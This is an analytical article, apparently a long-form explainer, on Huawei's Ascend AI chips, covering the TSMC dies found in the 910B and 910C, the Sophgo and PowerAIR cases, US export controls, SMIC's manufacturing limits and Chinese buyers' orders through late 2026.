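The 910C has about 77% of the H100's peak performance. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, concluded that it performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls. The specifications therefore don't support Huawei's claim that the 910C could match the H100, but they suggest better performance than DeepSeek estimated.

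In April 2025 Reuters, which Che had by then joined, reported that Huawei would begin mass shipments of the 910C as early as May. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, 653,000 of them 910Cs, compared with 507,000 Ascends in 2024. Some contained dies from TSMC. But industry sources told Reuters that Huawei had struggled to persuade large private technology companies to adopt the 910C in large quantities (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

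### The roadmap and the Ascend 950

In September 2025 Huawei published a timetable for its Ascend chips, which Che and Goh covered for Reuters. Huawei promised two versions of the Ascend 950 in 2026, the 950PR and the 950DT, followed by the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, according to Oninvest's *Huawei has found a way to compete in the AI race*. Huawei also announced systems that link large numbers of these chips. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, had described linking chips as a way to make up for individual chips being a generation behind Nvidia's.

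The 950PR reached customers roughly on schedule. Huawei sent out samples in January 2026 and planned to begin mass production in April, with full shipments in the second half of the year, according to the Reuters story *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (RTHK, 2026). Two people said customer tests of the chip had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. Huawei intended to ship about 750,000 in 2026.

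The sources said attitudes had changed because the 950PR responded faster and was more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, so developers could move their existing models more easily. Huawei had previously insisted on its own CANN system, and making the chip work better with CUDA was an admission that most developers would not switch to CANN voluntarily.

The new chip was also much cheaper than the 910B, which had cost up to 187,500 yuan two years earlier. The standard card would cost about 50,000 yuan and a version with faster HBM about 70,000. But Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Good sales would therefore not confirm Liu's 2023 claim, which was about training.

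The 950DT has greater memory bandwidth than the 910C and, unlike the 910C, has hardware that can calculate directly in FP8. This 8-bit number format takes up less memory and is quicker to process than larger formats. In June 2026 a Huawei vice-president said the 950DT would be available through the company's cloud service later in the year, according to TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026).

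### Who was buying by December 2026

DeepSeek gave the Ascend 950 its most important endorsement in April 2026, when it released V4, a model that runs on Huawei's chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had already ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs to offer V4 through their cloud services and use it in their own products, five people told The Information. The chip's price rose 20% in a few weeks. Demand increased again after the release, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). A popular model that already runs on Ascend makes switching from Nvidia easier, because its developer has done much of the software work for its users.

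DeepSeek has also reportedly ordered 160,000 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Taiwanese report, valued the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. The newsletter is weaker evidence than the Reuters stories, which cite people with knowledge of the purchases.

By the autumn, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, was claiming that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although the company conceded that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect. The claim is plausible, but higher sales would be weak evidence of which chips customers prefer, because the US and Chinese governments were restricting Nvidia's sales.

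Orders reported in October 2026 are better evidence of what buyers prefer. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to another Reuters story, BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is designed for powerful desktop computers, and the companies wanted it because they could not freely buy Nvidia's data-centre processors.

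The $35 billion total probably overstates what the customers expected to spend. One source said Nvidia had told its partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested, or about $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion worth. Customers who expect to receive only a fraction of their orders have a reason to request more than they need. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, well below an equal one-third share of the $35 billion.

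On 2 December 2026, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) carried a Reuters report, citing four people, that the three companies were redirecting some of their 2027 Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers because of new US restrictions. Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). At the prices reported in March, 15 billion yuan would buy between 214,000 and 300,000 950PRs, at least a quarter of the number Huawei planned to ship in 2026.

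Huawei will not receive all of the money that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance spend on Chinese chips. It should remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier, but Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chip designer it has invested in. Alibaba is concentrating on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own processors and also buy from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three had decided how much to spend, and limited Chinese production may prevent them from spending as much as they want.

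On 30 November, Huawei began selling overseas companies access to clusters of Ascend 950s through its cloud service, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

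## The Taiwanese-made dies found in the Ascend 910B

Chinese companies bought the Ascend 910B as a domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips, but in October 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made the main die in at least one 910B. The 2020 US rule was supposed to prevent TSMC from doing so without a licence.

### The teardown

TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card for servers, and ground down its processor to examine the silicon, according to heise online's *Surprise*. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) first reported the result on 22 October, citing people who knew about a report that was not public. Che covered TechInsights' finding for the Post the next day.

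TSMC and Huawei both issued careful denials. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and had itself contacted the US Commerce Department about the matter. Huawei said it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 rule took effect. Both statements could be true if another company ordered the dies and they then reached Huawei. Huawei also said it had "never launched the 910B chip", which is correct only in the sense that it never held a launch event, as customers had been buying the chip since 2023.

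Che's article of 27 October, reprinted as The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024), added analysts' views, including Arisa Liu's remark about porous sanctions. He credited Reuters with the news that TSMC had halted shipments to an unnamed customer. Fortune (2024) reported that a Taiwanese official had also confirmed the halt to the news agency AFP. Che wrote that nobody had established how much the customer had bought, whether it had any relationship with Huawei, or whether the dies TechInsights found had come through that customer. He noted that official Chinese media, which had celebrated the Mate 60 Pro's chip, mostly ignored the story.

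Industry insiders told Che that the incident implied China still had difficulty making advanced chips. The German research institute MERICS agreed in *Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*, while acknowledging that the breach raised questions about how well the controls worked. The controls did not keep TSMC's dies away from Huawei, but Huawei would have needed them much less if SMIC could have made enough.

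### Sophgo and the three million dies

Reuters' sources soon identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining equipment. Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B, according to *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, a Reuters story carried by Prothom Alo. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Reuters could not determine how the die had ended up in Huawei's processor.

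A match between two dies is unlikely to be a coincidence, because each contains billions of transistors in a particular layout. But the match does not show who passed the design or the finished dies from one company to the other. The US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, so it evidently did not accept the company's denial.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's order and had probably gone to Huawei. Reuters published the estimate in April 2025, in a story that BusinessWorld carried as *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*.

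If Heim is right, these dies were a large part of Huawei's supply. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, Huawei's Ascend shipments for 2024 and 2025 total about 1.3 million chips, which would need about 2.6 million dies even if all were 910Cs. TSMC's dies could therefore have covered both years' shipments, before packaging losses. They probably did not cover them all, since Huawei was also getting dies from SMIC.

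### The halt to Chinese AI-chip orders

On 8 November 2024 Che reported, citing one person, that TSMC had told its GPU and AI-chip clients in mainland China that from the following week it would stop taking their orders for 7-nanometre and finer chips. The source was right, but the Chinese trade site ijiwei had reported the news first, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*.

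Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters then reported, in *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips*, that the reason was an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department to TSMC. Such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular company, without the long process of writing a general rule. This one would also give officials time to check whether other TSMC customers were diverting chips to Huawei.

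On 12 November Che and his colleague Wency Chen reported that Chinese chip designers feared TSMC would extend the halt to ordinary computer processors, self-driving chips and high-end phone chips, according to Macao News' *China’s tech firms brace for more restrictions* (2024), a summary of their article. TSMC said only that it complied with the rules.

One of Che's sources later said the tighter checks had affected Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar Corex, three Chinese AI-chip start-ups that compete with Huawei. The checks were a response to Huawei's use of TSMC dies, but they may have helped Huawei by depriving its domestic rivals of their best manufacturer.

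### PowerAIR

Che's main original finding in this episode came on 10 January 2025. In *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor*, Che (2025) cited three unnamed sources and reported that TSMC had ended its relationship with PowerAIR after reviewing its clients. The teardown of the 910B had prompted the review.

Che also looked up the company in Singapore's business registry. PowerAIR was a private company registered in September 2023. Its office was in a downtown skyscraper, and its main activities were engineering design and consultancy. He could not reach it because it had no official website and no public phone number or email address. TSMC and Huawei did not respond to his questions. The article's account of Sophgo and the US order to TSMC came from Reuters.

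The three sources are good evidence that TSMC dropped PowerAIR, but Che did not report that PowerAIR had supplied Huawei, only that it was the second known company singled out for "possible involvement". Another supplier must have provided the dies for the earliest 910B servers. CSET had found 910Bs in server products as early as 2022, and iFlytek unveiled a server containing the chip in August 2023, a month before PowerAIR was registered.

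### The US investigation of TSMC

By April 2025 the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, and two people told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in illegal sales, or around $170 for each of three million dies. The fine would have been just over 1% of the $88.3 billion in revenue that analysts expected TSMC to earn in 2024.

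TSMC acknowledged in its *2024 Annual Report* that one of its chips might have ended up with a restricted company or in that company's products, and said it was cooperating with the authorities. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits* (2025) reported TSMC's defence that a foundry has limited information about who uses its chips after a customer receives them. But a foundry has the design before it makes a chip, and Heim argued that TSMC should not have made this one for any company headquartered in China, because it was plainly for AI.

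No penalty or settlement appears to have become public by December 2026. As of February, the department had certainly not imposed a fine of the size Reuters described. That month it fined Applied Materials about $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to China, which *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) called the second-highest penalty in the agency's history. The highest was probably still the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. The department may have dropped the TSMC case, or it may still be negotiating.

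### Whether the 910B was home-grown

Before the teardown, many analysts assumed that SMIC made the 910B. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, a Tom's Hardware article, gave the most detailed physical argument for this, based on photographs of the dies. The 910B's die measured about 666 mm², compared with 456 mm² for the TSMC-made 910, even though it had 25 cores instead of 32. Tom's Hardware took this as a sign that SMIC's process fit fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC's. It thought it unlikely that Huawei had instead enlarged and improved each core.

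But CSET found that Huawei had added a second vector unit to each core, so at least some of the extra area has another explanation. Identifying the factory requires measurements of the transistors and wiring, such as those TechInsights made on the Kirin 9000s, because die size cannot show where a chip was made.

Both foundries most likely made 910B dies. Daily Mirror's *Huawei uses TSMC loophole to bypass US chip ban* cites reports from mid-2024 that Huawei and SMIC had tried to make the chip but had poor results, partly because they were short of parts for their machines. TechInsights' finding proves that TSMC made some 910B dies, but it isn't evidence that SMIC made none. The share each foundry made is unknown.

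The later 910C also relied on TSMC. TechInsights (2025) finished its first analyses of that chip in August 2025, and in October it said it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Finding the dies in multiple samples is stronger evidence than finding them in a single 910B.

GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* reported that TSMC said the dies came from wafers it made before September 2020. That is hard to believe if the dies match Sophgo's order, because TSMC was still shipping to Sophgo in October 2024. The article also described the 910C as two 910B dies in one package, and the 910B reached the market two years after the supposed cut-off.

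"Home-grown" is therefore accurate for the design of the 910B and 910C, which Huawei's engineers did in China, but not for the manufacture of every chip. This matters to buyers who chose Ascend believing that Washington could not cut off the supply, because Washington did cut off the supply of TSMC dies.

### SMIC's capacity

Once its stock of TSMC dies runs out, Huawei has to rely on Chinese factories. On 8 November 2024, the day of his report on TSMC's notice, Che also covered an SMIC earnings call in *US chip restrictions hinder AI ambitions of China's top chip foundry*. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts that "we can't produce competitive products such as GPUs" because of limits on its manufacturing processes. According to the full article, which a user copied to the industry forum SemiWiki, SMIC could still profit from AI by making simpler parts, such as power-supply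 chips.

Zhao made the remark on the record, and Counterpoint Research recorded a similar statement from the same call. But the remark does not prove that SMIC made no Ascend dies, since the company had legal reasons not to admit making chips for Huawei. Zhao may also have meant that SMIC's AI chips could not compete with TSMC's, which was true.

Unnamed sources gave a similar account that month. Gao and Wu (2024) reported in *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* that SMIC's 7-nanometre lines had poor yields and unreliable output, and that Huawei's next two Ascend chips would have to stay at 7 nanometres until at least 2026. On one trial line, engineers had replaced Chinese machines with foreign ones to get reasonable output.

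A poor manufacturing process reduces the output of AI chips more than that of phone chips because AI chips are much larger. About 80 dies the size of the 910B's fit on a standard wafer, compared with about 600 Kirin 9000s dies. A larger die is also more likely to contain a defect. The 910B's die has 6.2 times the area of the Kirin's, so if defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, a process that produced 80% working phone dies would produce about 25% working AI dies (0.8 to the power of 6.2), or 20 per wafer.

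Huawei can improve on this by switching off faulty cores and selling the rest of the chip, which is presumably why the 910B3 uses only 20 of the 25 cores on its die. Even so, Huawei gives up hundreds of phone processors for each wafer that SMIC uses for Ascend chips. Gao and Wu's source said the company needed tens of millions of phone processors a year, and hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips.

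### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei also needs HBM for every Ascend processor, and on 26 November 2024 Che warned that Washington was about to restrict it. Almost all of the supply then came from South Korea. SK Hynix and Samsung each had about 48% of the world market in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post, so losing access to both would leave Huawei with almost no other suppliers.

The restriction came six days later, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* listed it first among the package's eight major changes. It covered HBM2, which was already several years old, and everything more advanced, according to The Edge Singapore, so Huawei could not avoid it by using slightly older memory.

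Huawei seems to have relied on stockpiled memory at first. The 910Cs that TechInsights opened in 2025 contained HBM2E, an improved version of HBM2, from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both suppliers say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle News' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Each 910C has eight stacks of memory, so the 653,000 that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025 would have used more than five million stacks.

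The Korean memory in the 910C does not disprove Huawei's September 2025 claim to have its own HBM, because Huawei could have been preparing the new memory for the Ascend 950. But even if Huawei had a working design, its announcement did not settle whether it could make millions of stacks. A teardown of several 950s would at least show whether their memory is Chinese.

### Ascend output in late 2026

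The figures for 2026 are mostly plans. Particle News, relaying Bloomberg's 2025 reporting, put Huawei's targets at about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds. By March 2026, Reuters' sources were saying Huawei also intended to ship about 750,000 950PRs. The two chips together would need at least 1.95 million dies, so Huawei must have found more capacity, cut its plans for the 910C or counted on dies already in stock.

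In August 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that buyers had taken all the available 910Cs, so demand was not the constraint. It also reported that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. The sell-out does not show how many 910Cs Huawei made, because a product can sell out at any level of production.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the American research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI attributed the gap to Huawei making far fewer chips than Nvidia and to its best chips doing less work for the same power. A shortage of electricity is unlikely to be the reason, since China has plenty.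 If Huawei had chips to spare, its flagship data centre would be an obvious place to put them, though it may have spread them over many smaller sites, and one site cannot give a national total.
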